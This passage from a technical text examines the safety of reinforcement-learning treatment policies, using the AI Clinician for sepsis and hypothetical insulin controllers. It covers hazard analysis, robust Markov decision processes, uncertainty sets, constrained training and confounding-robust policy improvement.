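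The team then lists hazards, which are situations that could lead to harm. In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021) adapted a method from the chemical industry. For each step between the policy's recommendation and the patient, they asked what would happen if it was omitted, done when not needed, delayed or done wrongly. They found 19 possible causes of one hazard, a sudden change in the dose of a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels). One cause was a state with too few features to describe the patient, but others lay outside the policy, such as a kinked line or a syringe that contained only saline.

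For each omission, the team can choose among four responses. It can measure the factor and add it to the state, or bound it by assuming a worst case and checking that the policy stays safe up to that point. It can exclude the affected patients or periods from the intended use. Or it can let the policy run and hand the decision to a person when signs of the problem appear. For insulin, the result might look like this:

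| Omitted factor | How it misleads the policy | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Glucose falls further than the dose explains, during the activity and for hours afterwards | Measure: add an activity sensor and a button for announcing planned exercise |
| Illness | Infection usually raises insulin needs, while vomiting can leave insulin with no food to act on | Exclude: the wearer stops automated dosing and follows a plan agreed with the clinic |
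| Unannounced meals | Glucose rises with no recorded cause, so insulin appears to have weakened | Bound: test meals of up to 100 g of carbohydrate at any hour, and limit correction doses to what those tests show to be safe |
| Sensor faults | A falsely high reading prompts insulin that the wearer does not need | Hand over: after an implausible jump, pause corrections and ask for a finger-prick test |
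| Missed doses | A leaking tube delivers less insulin than the log shows | Hand over: if glucose stays high despite insulin, ask the wearer to check the tube |

Each of these responses has a drawback. Old pump logs contain no activity data, so measuring exercise means collecting new records before training the policy. Excluding illness works only if the wearer notices early that she is ill. Handing over a decision requires someone who is awake and able to act, but sensors often give wrong readings at night, when the wearer lies on them.

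### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is the best-known policy of this kind for sepsis. One of the main dangers of sepsis is falling blood pressure, which intensive care teams treat with intravenous fluids, which refill the circulation, and with vasopressors. The best balance between the two is uncertain. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained it to recommend doses of both.

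| Part of the model | In the AI Clinician |
|---|---|
| Data | 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital, 80% of them for training, with up to 72 hours from each in four-hour steps |
| State | 48 variables, including age, earlier illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment received, which an algorithm grouped into 750 clusters |
| Action | One of five fluid volumes combined with one of five vasopressor doses |
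| Transition model | Frequencies counted from the records, leaving out transitions seen fewer than five times |
| Reward | +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission, −100 if not |
| Discount factor | 0.99 |

The researchers then evaluated the policy on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units. They estimated that it would benefit patients much more than the clinicians' own decisions did, but other researchers dispute this estimate. The policy recommended less fluid than the clinicians gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the clinicians used them 17% of the time.

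The forty-eight variables omit much of what a doctor at the bedside would use. The most important omission is probably the cause of the low blood pressure. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* explains that clinicians choose between fluids and vasopressors by judging whether the patient has too little circulating volume, slack blood vessels or both, and that the data are usually insufficient to tell whether the heart is pumping adequately. Two patients can therefore fall into the same cluster even though fluid would help one and overload the other's failing heart. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* adds that hospital records do not contain clinicians' overall impression of the patient, which may bias what a policy learns.

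The AI Clinician's developers have themselves appealed to unrecorded reasons for a treatment decision. Critics who had built a similar model published the chart of a patient whose mean arterial pressure stayed at about 50 mmHg, below the guideline minimum of 65, for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that external factors most probably explained the decision and that the critics should perhaps have excluded the patient. That is plausible, but it also means that a policy can learn the wrong thing from such a record. In the same reply, the developers described the AI Clinician as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

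The records also show laboratory results earlier than clinicians received them, because the database dates each result from when staff took the sample. The model therefore treats clinicians as having known results that were not yet available. The policy would also have to wait for these results if it were used at the bedside.

### Testing for known hazards

A team that included some of the AI Clinician's developers later examined it with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). In this method, analysts trace each hazard of the whole system to a requirement on the learned component, then collect evidence that the component meets it. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), the analysis identified a basic problem with the policy, which had no fixed rule to stop it from making obviously dangerous decisions.

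In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) defined four hazards, covering too little and too much of each treatment. To test for each one, they selected every decision point in the Boston records at which the patient's measurements made a certain action dangerous, then counted how often the clinicians and the policy chose that action.

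| Hazardous decision | Patient's condition | Decision points | Clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean arterial pressure below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 mmHg | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Low arterial pressure and low pressure in the central veins, a rough sign of too little fluid | 661 | 53.8% |
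| Maximum fluid | Normal or high arterial pressure, high central venous pressure and more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | 9,409 | 37.4% |

Clinicians made at least one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (2.2%), and the AI Clinician did so at 20,079. The AI Clinician did significantly better in three scenarios, but the difference in the third row of the table could have been due to chance.

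Festor and colleagues then subtracted 30 points from the reward for every hazardous decision and retrained the policy. The number of hazardous recommendations fell by 1,150, or about 6%, to 18,929. This was 12% below the clinicians' figure, but most of that gap existed before the penalty was added. A penalty lowers an action's reward but doesn't forbid it, so a policy will still choose the action wherever the model predicts a large enough gain.

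The clinicians' figures are unlikely to mean that intensive care doctors neglected dangerously low blood pressure more than half the time. Festor and colleagues found that the untreated patients tended to have less organ failure and lower levels of lactate, which rises when oxygen supply is poor, so their doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers tried to exclude them. Doctors also deliberately raise blood pressure after some brain haemorrhages.

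If the record lacks the reason for a decision, the test counts a justified choice as unsafe, and training with the new penalty steers the policy away from that choice. The study did not check whether patients fared worse after the decisions it labelled hazardous. Its results show that retraining can reduce a behaviour that experts have specified, but they are weak evidence that the policy is safer than doctors. Festor and colleagues also name hazards that they left for later, such as giving rapid fluid to patients with heart failure.

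### Abrupt changes in dose

A policy can choose a reasonable dose at every step and still be dangerous because it changes the dose too abruptly between steps. The body clears noradrenaline, a common vasopressor, within minutes, so suddenly stopping a high dose can cause blood pressure to collapse. Suddenly starting a high dose can cause dangerously high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually.

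Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for sudden dose changes in a related neural-network policy trained on the same Boston database. They counted the patients whose dose jumped between zero and the highest level in a single step. Among 2,160 test patients, this happened to 57 (2.6%) under their clinicians and would have happened to 756 (35%) under the learned policy. The state described the patient at the current step but did not include the change from the previous dose.

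This omission was easy to fix because the previous dose was already in the records. Jia and colleagues added the change in dose to the state and modified the training objective to penalize large jumps. The number of patients with a jump fell to 170, or 7.9%, still three times the clinicians' rate. They made both changes at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

The repair also reduced the policy's estimated value from 10.9 to 8.07, compared with 7.16 for the clinicians. If those estimates are right, about three quarters of the policy's apparent advantage over the clinicians depended on behaviour the researchers considered unsafe. A developer who looked only at the estimated value would have preferred the original policy.

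### Checking surprising predictions against clinical notes

The tests for hazards and abrupt changes start from a danger that someone has already named. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) started instead from the model's strangest predictions. They rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and looked for states in which the policy recommended far more aggressive treatment than clinicians usually gave, and for patients who fared much worse than the model predicted. For each selected patient, they simulated five courses of treatment under the policy and compared them with the full clinical notes.

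The first patient was a woman recovering well from coronary bypass surgery. An earlier scan had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and clinicians had already reduced or stopped her fluids and vasopressors. The policy recommended restarting both. Nothing in its state indicated that she had just had heart surgery.

The recommendation for aggressive treatment was based on only six patients in the training data for her state, all of whom survived. Clinicians had most often given patients in that state very little fluid and no vasopressor, and 148 of the 161 patients treated this way survived. If both treatments had the same survival rate, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The rule against rare transitions did not exclude the aggressive treatment, because six is above the cut-off of five.

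The second patient had collapsed, and doctors found advanced lung cancer and pneumonia. He died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. In all five simulations he was alive after 90 days, although the policy changed only his fluids and vasopressors. The state did not include the cancer, and the reward was based on survival even though survival was no longer the goal.

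In several simulations, patients also left intensive care implausibly early, some within four hours. Ji and colleagues traced this to how the data were prepared. The records stop after 20 steps, and the developers' code added an ending to any longer stay at that point, as if the patient had been discharged or had died. The model cannot represent that these endings occur only at the cut-off, so it spreads them over earlier steps and predicts that even a critically ill patient may leave at any time. Of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% ended with the patient still on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9% in the training records.

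The developers had checked the model's fit but missed that it produced too many short stays. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues reported that 2.5 million simulated stays lasted 14.5 steps on average, compared with 14.4 in the data, and that mortality matched almost exactly. Comparing the full distributions of stay length, rather than only the averages, would have exposed the error without any clinical notes, but the notes gave Ji and colleagues a reason to look.

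Their method selects extreme cases, so it may miss an omission that shifts every recommendation slightly in the wrong direction without making any single case look surprising. It also relies on the missing factor being mentioned in the notes.

### What reviewers do not think of

Experts can list only the factors they think of, so the list depends partly on which experts are chosen. Jia and colleagues' hazard review involved two safety engineers, two machine learning engineers and one intensive care consultant. It included no nurse, although Jia and colleagues point out that nurses usually adjust the doses at the bedside. The team also did not consider what happens if a vasopressor is given too early, because doctors are still debating whether earlier treatment is better.

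Developers can list a factor and still fail to exclude every case it affects. The AI Clinician's developers knew that doctors sometimes stop trying to prolong life, and they excluded patients whose vasopressors had been stopped and who died within a day of the end of their data. The man with lung cancer stayed in the dataset because he moved to comfort care 12 days after his data ended.

None of these sepsis studies measured how many omissions its reviewers missed. Two teams could estimate this number by working separately and comparing their lists, as ecologists estimate an animal population from how many marked animals they recapture. If one team finds 20 omissions, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is $20 \times 15 / 10 = 30$. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The calculation assumes that the teams' oversights are independent.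 Two teams of intensive care doctors will tend to notice and overlook the same things, which makes the estimate too low.

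## Training a policy to withstand model error

After listing the factors its model omits, a team still has to train the policy on a model that is wrong somewhere. Robust training replaces the single transition model with a set of models, called an uncertainty set, and searches for the policy whose worst result across the set is best. If the true model is in the set, the policy is guaranteed to do at least that well on average. The guarantee does not cover models outside the set, and an omitted factor can easily put the real system there.

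### Two doses

Suppose a controller must choose between a high and a low dose of insulin. The high dose has a reward of 10 points and a 2% risk of hypoglycaemia. The low dose controls glucose less well, so its reward is 8 points, but its risk is only 0.5%. If hypoglycaemia occurs, the controller gets no reward and loses 100 points. The expected score for a dose with reward $b$ and risk $q$ is therefore $b(1-q) - 100q$, which is 7.8 for the high dose and 7.46 for the low one. A policy trained on these estimates gives the high dose.

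The designer doubts the estimates and allows for either risk being up to three times as large. In the worst case, the high dose is then worth 3.4 and the low dose 6.38, so robust training picks the low dose. This choice gives up 0.34 points if the estimates are right and gains 2.98 if both risks are three times the estimates.

Suppose the wearer takes a bicycle ride that nobody records, which raises the risk of the low dose to 8%. The value of that dose is then −0.64, about seven points below the supposed guarantee of 6.38. The arithmetic was correct, but the uncertainty set only covered increases in risk up to a factor of three, and the ride multiplied the risk by sixteen. The low dose may still be better than the high dose, since the ride probably makes the high dose more dangerous too, but anyone who approved the controller because of the guarantee relied on a number that did not apply.

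### The robust Markov decision process

Real policies make many decisions in sequence, so the worst case has to cover all of them. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, began from the observation that the best policy can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which analysts often estimate badly. They and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, arrived at the same formulation. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the uncertainty set and $V^{\pi}_T$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under transition model $T$, the problem is

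$$\max_{\pi} \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_T(s_0).$$

One can think of the minimum as the choice of an imaginary opponent who picks the model after seeing the policy. The problem becomes manageable if the opponent can choose the transition probabilities for each state and action from a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$, independently of its other choices. Iyengar called this property rectangularity, because any horizontal position in a rectangle can be combined with any vertical position.

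The solution then works backwards. Let $W(s')$ be the best value that the controller can guarantee from the next state onwards. The opponent's choice at $(s,a)$ affects the total only through the average of $W$ over next states. Making that average as small as possible uses up none of the opponent's later options, so the opponent does so at every step. The controller takes the action with the best remaining value:

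$$W(s) = \max_{a}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, W(s')\Big].$$

This is the worst-case Bellman equation. If two guesses at $W$ differ by at most $\delta$ in every state, applying the right-hand side to each gives results that differ by at most $\gamma\delta$. An algorithm can therefore start from any guess, apply the right-hand side repeatedly and converge to the only solution.

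The argument still holds if the opponent changes models between steps. The guarantee therefore also covers a hidden factor that comes and goes, such as exercise, provided that the probabilities stay inside the set at every step, which they did not in the two-dose example.

### What rectangularity costs

A rectangular set contains patients who could not exist. Suppose a fixed dosing rule loses 10 points each morning if the patient is resistant to insulin, and 10 points each night if she is sensitive to it. If her sensitivity is constant but unknown, the rule loses 10 points a day either way. A rectangular set also includes the case where she is resistant in the morning and sensitive at night, so the worst-case loss is 20 points a day.

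The assumption can also hide the value of learning. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describes a controller that repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a state with a reward of 1 and the other to a state with no reward, but the designer doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.99, the best policy that ignores the past chooses by coin toss every time and earns 24.9. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first choice, observes the result and then keeps to the better action earns 49.3. But if the set treats the two actions separately, the opponent can make both lead to the state with no reward. Every policy then has a guaranteed value of zero, so robust training does not favour one that learns.

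A milder version, s-rectangularity, lets the opponent choose separately for each state, but its choices for the different actions in a state can be linked. The best policy may then have to be randomized, which Grand-Clément notes is hard to explain to healthcare practitioners.

Without rectangularity, even computing the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2024) shows that the two rectangular kinds of set are in general the only ones for which a step-by-step equation can solve the problem. A designer who wants to model a patient as having one unknown insulin sensitivity therefore has to use an approximate method or accept the extra pessimism of a rectangular set.

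### Measuring how far a model may stray

Most designers build $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ by including every distribution within some distance of $\hat{p}$, the estimated distribution over next states. How they measure distance matters as much as how large a distance they allow.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. The worst-case distribution within a radius of 0.04 moves 4 percentage points of probability from the best outcomes to the worst one.

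Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_{s'} p(s') \log\big(p(s')/\hat{p}(s')\big)$, compares probabilities by their ratio. Doubling a tiny probability adds little to the divergence, so rare events can become several times more common within a small radius.

The table applies these rules to the two doses, with each radius set so that the high dose's risk can rise from 2% to 6%.

| Uncertainty set | High dose: worst risk and value | Low dose: worst risk and value | Robust choice |
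|---|---|---|---|
| Either risk may triple | 6%, 3.40 | 1.5%, 6.38 | Low |
| Total variation, radius 0.04 | 6%, 3.40 | 4.5%, 3.14 | High |
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.0267 | 6%, 3.40 | 2.9%, 4.90 | Low |

The high dose has the same worst-case risk under all three sets, but total variation reverses the decision because it adds the same four points to each dose's risk, which removes most of the low dose's advantage. A designer who uses a distance measure from a software library without checking how it affects rare harms could end up with a "robust" policy that chooses the riskier dose.

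Kullback-Leibler sets have a more serious weakness when a factor is missing, because they can't include outcomes whose estimated probability is zero. The divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives such an outcome a positive probability. If nobody's glucose fell below 54 mg/dL in the records, and the estimated probability is therefore zero, no Kullback-Leibler set of any size allows for that event, but a total variation set can.

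Wasserstein distance can also limit how far the opponent changes the model's predictions. It multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves. With a limit of 2 mg/dL, the opponent can lower every glucose forecast by 2 mg/dL or lower 4% of them by 50 mg/dL. Total variation would count the first shift, which is clinically trivial, as a complete change of distribution. However, Wasserstein distance requires the designer to define a distance between any two states, which is easy for glucose alone but difficult for the AI Clinician's 48 variables.

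Kullback-Leibler sets remain popular partly because they are cheap to compute. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, found that they added practically nothing to the computing cost. The search over distributions reduces to a search for one number, $\lambda$:

$$\min_{p} \mathbb{E}_{p}[W] = \max_{\lambda > 0}\Big\{-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}_{\hat{p}}\big[e^{-W/\lambda}\big] - \lambda\rho\Big\},$$

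where $\rho$ is the radius. The logarithm causes trouble for algorithms that learn from experience without an explicit model. Ordinary Q-learning can update from one observed transition, because the errors average out. The logarithm of an average is not the average of the logarithms, however, so here a single transition gives a biased update. According to *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026), existing methods typically draw several next states from the same starting point at every update. A simulator can supply them, but a patient lives through each moment only once.

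### Three ways to train

Most robust control problems in practice have too many states to list. Robots and insulin pumps, for example, have continuous states, and engineers train neural networks to control them in three main ways.

The simplest method is domain randomisation. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws new physical parameters $\theta$, such as friction or a patient's insulin sensitivity, and the algorithm maximises average performance, $\mathbb{E}_{\theta}[V^{\pi}_{\theta}]$. This prepares the policy for values of $\theta$ inside the sampled range, and a policy with memory can roughly estimate the current value. Randomisation can't vary a factor that the simulator leaves out, such as exercise. Raising insulin sensitivity imitates part of the effect of exercise, but only if the simulator can change the sensitivity partway through an episode, because people don't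 exercise for the whole episode.

In adversarial training, a second learner, the adversary, tries to make the policy fail, and the two improve against each other. The adversary might push a walking robot with limited force or distort its sensor readings. It can also reproduce the effect of a factor that the simulator leaves out. In the earlier example, a ride made glucose fall by an extra 40 mg/dL in an hour. An adversary allowed to remove up to 40 mg/dL an hour would expose the policy to the same fall, even though the simulator doesn't model muscles. But unless the designer also limits how often the adversary acts, it will use its full strength whenever that harms the policy's performance, as if the wearer exercised all day.

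Distributionally robust reinforcement learning usually refers to methods that apply the worst-case Bellman equation to a set of distributions around an estimated one, often with neural networks. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents it as a response to the simulation-to-reality gap and other uncertainty about the environment. An early version, *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017), adapted Q-learning and related algorithms to learn robust policies from samples. These methods can also learn from recorded data when there is no simulator with parameters to vary. They cover an omitted factor if it only changes the probabilities of outcomes that the state already describes, and by no more than the set allows.

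None of the three can represent a harm that is missing from the state. For example, a leaking insulin tube can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. If the state contains glucose but not ketones, the policy will not learn that ketoacidosis is worse than ordinary high glucose, however much the designer varies the glucose transitions.

### What robust training has achieved in tests

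In an early and influential DeepMind study, *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) trained controllers on nine simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Each uncertainty set contained three versions of a task, such as three pole lengths. During training, the controllers acted only in the unaltered task, but their value estimates used the worst of the three possible next states. The researchers repeated every training run five times and tested each controller on three versions absent from training.

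The robust controllers outperformed ordinary ones on all nine tasks. Training the ordinary controllers for three times as many episodes did not close the gap in the two tasks where the researchers tried it, and sometimes made them perform worse. Domain randomisation over the same three versions also did significantly worse than robust training in those two tasks.

A further experiment shows that this success depended on the choice of training set. The original set for a pendulum task had arms of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres, and the test used arms of 1.5 to 1.7 metres. When Mankowitz and colleagues replaced the longest training arm with one of 1.3, 1.4 or 2.0 metres, performance improved as the set came closer to the test conditions. They had chosen both the sets and the tests by hand, and both varied arm length. The experiment therefore shows that robust training can work beyond the listed values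 of a known parameter, but it provides little evidence about unmodelled factors such as a loose joint.

In a much larger comparison, *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 robust and 6 standard algorithms on simulated walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. They trained each algorithm with five random seeds, froze the policies and tested them under 220 altered conditions, with 20 episodes for each. The alterations included changed physics, noisy sensors, distorted actions and delays. Both groups did worse as the alterations grew. On a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference scores for each task, the robust algorithms led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four levels of alteration. Their lead was smallest, at 5.1 points, at the most severe level, where a designer would most want robust training to help.

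Algorithms did not reliably do best under the kind of alteration they were built for. Domain randomisation combined with one standard algorithm did best under changed physics, but also under delayed actions. An algorithm trained against distorted observations did best under distorted observations, but also under distorted actions. The good result for domain randomisation contrasts with the 2019 findings. However, the earlier comparison randomised over only three versions of each task and used a different base algorithm, so neither study establishes which approach is better in general.

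Algorithms that learned from fixed datasets gained little from robust training. Most performed about as well as the standard algorithms they were built on, whereas algorithms that could interact with a simulator often improved a great deal. Chen and colleagues suggest that the datasets may not have covered the altered conditions, and that offline algorithms already tend to avoid unfamiliar actions. This is discouraging for medicine, where most policies learn from records.

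Performance fell most when several factors changed at once. Under combined changes, the strongest online algorithm and the strongest offline algorithm both fell below half of their normal scores on a hopping robot and a pushing task. Delay alone reduced the hopping score by about two thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over. Conditions in real deployments rarely change one at a time, so a policy that has passed a series of single-factor tests may still fail when the factors occur together.

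### Keeping harm within a limit

In the two-dose example, the designer set a penalty of 100 points for hypoglycaemia, but many designers would rather set a limit on harm. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020) pointed out that wear and uncalibrated sensors can make a controller break such limits as well as lose reward. They trained controllers in simulation to handle both problems.

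The robust constrained problem requires the limit to hold in every model in the set:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{T \in \mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{r,T} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{T \in \mathcal{U}} V^{\pi}_{c,T} \le d,$$

where $V_r$ is the expected reward and $V_c$ the expected harm. If the limit is a 3% risk of hypoglycaemia, both doses satisfy it at their estimated risks. Once either risk may triple, the high dose reaches 6% and is no longer allowed, while the low dose reaches 1.5% and is. The unrecorded ride takes the low dose to 8%, so the limit fails for the same reason as the value guarantee did.

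Algorithms for ordinary constrained problems usually replace the limit on harm with a penalty, solve the resulting problem and adjust the penalty until the limit holds. This relies on strong duality, which means that, with the right penalty, the penalised problem has the same best value as the limited one. Robustness complicates this because the model that is worst for reward need not be the one that is worst for harm. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) presents a method that does not rely on strong duality. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) is another recent attempt to train for safety and robustness jointly.

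Chen and colleagues' results show why the limit needs separate attention. They trained a robotic arm to open a drawer while keeping its joints away from the ends of their travel. A policy trained with domain randomisation reached 99.6% on task performance but exceeded the permitted joint cost in every episode. SPiDR, an algorithm that penalises actions whose safety is uncertain across randomised models, matched that performance and stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes. Task performance alone would not have distinguished the two policies. Even SPiDR exceeded the limit in about one episode in six, which might be acceptable when opening a drawer but would not be in a task involving a patient.

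### Hidden confounders in the records

Uncertainty sets built around an estimate suit errors that could be in either direction, but hidden confounding biases the estimate itself, in a direction that the records can't show. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) therefore models uncertainty in how clinicians chose treatments. The method assumes that hidden information changes the odds of treatment by at most a factor $\Gamma$, an assumption known as the marginal sensitivity model. It looks for the policy that improves most on a baseline, such as current practice, under the least favourable explanation of the records that this limit allows. If no policy is sure to improve on the baseline, it keeps the baseline.

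In the earlier infection example, 180 of the 1,000 untreated patients died (18%), compared with 27.5% of all 2,000 patients. This made never treating look better than the clinicians' own decisions.

Treatment odds were even overall. If hidden severity can multiply the odds of treatment by up to $\Gamma$, a patient who went untreated may have had only a $1/(1+\Gamma)$ chance of doing so, and may therefore stand for as many as $1+\Gamma$ similar patients in the whole group. In the worst case, this applies to all 180 who died, and the death rate from never treating is

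$$\frac{180\,(1+\Gamma)}{2000}.$$

In this example, the odds that a severe patient was treated were four to one, so the correct value of $\Gamma$ is 4. The worst-case death rate is then 45%, far above the clinicians' 27.5%, so the method keeps current practice. This avoids the 50 extra deaths that never treating would have caused, but it also means not saving the 50 people whom treating everyone would have saved, because the records alone aren't enough to rule out that the drug is harmful.

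If the analyst had assumed a $\Gamma$ of 1.5, the method would have calculated a worst-case death rate of 22.5% for a policy of never treating, and would have replaced current practice with that policy. The true death rate under it was 30%.

Kallus and Zhou tested their method on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran an observational study and a clinical trial side by side. They learned policies from the observational records and evaluated them on the trial data, which hidden confounding could not bias. With realistic amounts of confounding, the robust method could improve on the baseline, while policies that ignored the confounding did harm. Few treatments have both kinds of study, and a good trial reduces the need to learn from observational records. The method also handles only a single decision. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020)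 extends the approach to policies that act repeatedly, where a hidden factor can influence every decision.

### How much caution is too much

Robust policies can be too cautious, as Mankowitz and colleagues acknowledged in 2019. In the two-dose example, this happens if the policy can also give no insulin, which is worth 3 points and carries no risk of hypoglycaemia. The uncertainty set must let risks grow sixteenfold to cover the evening ride. The low dose is then worth −0.64 points in the worst case, so the robust policy withholds insulin every evening. On evenings without exercise, withholding it is worth 4.46 points less than giving the low dose.

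Caution about model error can also lead a policy to intervene more. *Robust Policies for Proactive ICU Transfers* (Grand-Clément, Chan and colleagues, 2020) studies when to move hospital patients to intensive care before they deteriorate, allowing for errors in the estimated risks. The published version, *Robustness of Proactive Intensive Care Unit Transfer Policies* (2022), shows that under fairly general assumptions the best policy moves every patient above a certain severity, as long as there are beds. Assuming faster deterioration would tend to lower that threshold. A hospital could then fill its intensive care beds with patients who might have been fine on the ward, leaving none for the next emergency.

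One remedy is to make the set only as large as the data require. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem, 2010) builds the set as a confidence region that contains the true parameters with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The policy's guarantee then holds with at least that probability. Suppose the 0.5% risk came from 5 episodes of hypoglycaemia in 1,000 doses. The 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so a set that lets the risk triple is wider than the data require. With 50 episodes in 10,000 doses, the interval narrows to about 0.4% to 0.7%.

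This handles sampling error well, but it makes omitted factors more dangerous. More data moves the edge of the set towards 0.5%, while the risk after a ride stays at 8%. The 95% refers to repeated samples from the same model and does not measure whether the model has the right variables.

Soft robustness, another compromise, averages over the models in the set instead of taking the worst. If one evening in ten follows exercise, and exercise multiplies both risks by sixteen, the average values are 6.65 for the low dose, 4.50 for the high dose and 3 for none. The soft-robust policy therefore gives the low dose, which seems sensible overall but leaves the wearer with an 8% risk after every ride. In the 2019 experiments, soft-robust controllers beat ordinary ones in eight of the nine tasks but never beat the fully robust ones, and their performance fell as the alterations grew.

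The third approach is adaptation. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes unstable training and over-cautious policies to fixing the uncertainty set's size in advance, and instead adjusts it during training. A policy can also adapt during use by working out which model it faces, as in Grand-Clément's two-action example. The first wrong guess in that example lost one point, but an insulin controller that has to cause hypoglycaemia to discover that its wearer has been cycling has already harmed the wearer by the time it adapts.

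Measuring the factor works better than any of these. With a sensor that detected exercise, the controller could give the low dose on ordinary evenings and none after a ride, for an average of 7.01. Robust training makes most sense for factors the team cannot measure.

### Choosing the size of the set and testing it

*Robust Multistage Decision Making* (Delage and Iancu, 2015) describes the size of the uncertainty set as a way for decision-makers to express their aversion to ambiguity. For a safety case, the size should also reflect how wrong the model could be. Statistical error sets the minimum, and the team can then consider how much further each factor on its list of omissions could shift the probabilities. In Joubert and colleagues' study, time with glucose below 70 mg/dL rose sixfold during exercise. This suggests that a threefold allowance is too small, although the figure is not a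 risk per dose.

It then helps to find where the decision changes. If $k$ is the largest factor by which the risks may grow, the robust choice is the high dose for $k$ below 1.2, the low dose from there to about 9.3, and no insulin above that. A team that believes the true factor is between 2 and 8 can choose the low dose without settling the exact value. If it thinks 16 is possible, it has to decide whether to measure exercise or accept the consequences.

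The distance may be a poor guide to how much a change harms performance. Chen and colleagues tested a robot that used camera images to insert a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur changed the images about a seventh as much as a change in brightness did, but the robot kept only a third of its normal performance under blur and lost almost nothing under the brightness change. A set defined by how much the image changes would have had to include very large, harmless shifts in brightness before it gave the same protection against blur.

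A team with records from several hospitals can partly test whether the uncertainty set is large enough. The team builds the set from some of the hospitals and counts how often the transition frequencies at the others fall outside it, after allowing for chance. If a set meant to cover 95% of hospitals misses 30% of them, it is too small. The test can reveal factors that differ between hospitals, but not a factor that is missing from all of their records and affects them equally.

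A more direct test is to remove a factor that the simulator contains, such as exercise, and train policies without it, using uncertainty sets of several sizes. The team then restores the factor and checks whether each policy still meets its guarantee. It should use some omissions to choose the set's size and keep others for the final test. Otherwise, it will only have tuned the set to omissions it already knows about.

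## Restricting what the policy may do

A team can also limit a policy's actions directly, either by writing a limit on harm into the training objective or by checking each action before the pump, robot or aircraft carries it out. Both methods need a model to identify harmful actions, so a factor missing from that model can make them fail too.

### Training under a limit on harm

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary decision process. The designer looks for the policy that solves

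$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le d,$$

where $V_r^{\pi}$ is the expected discounted reward and $V_c^{\pi}$ the expected discounted cost.

In the earlier insulin example, without the 100-point penalty, the high dose earns 9.8 points on average with a 2% risk of hypoglycaemia, and the low dose earns 7.96 with a 0.5% risk. Suppose the designer limits the risk to 1%.

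Lagrangian training turns this limit into a price on harm, the multiplier $\lambda$:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; V_r^{\pi} - \lambda\,(V_c^{\pi} - d).$$

The algorithm runs the current policy and improves it on reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. It then raises $\lambda$ if the cost was above the limit, or lowers it, but never below zero, if the cost was under. In the example, the two doses are equally attractive when $\lambda$ is about 123 points per episode of hypoglycaemia. Below that value, the policy gives the high dose and breaks the limit, so $\lambda$ rises until the policy switches to the low dose, and then falls again.

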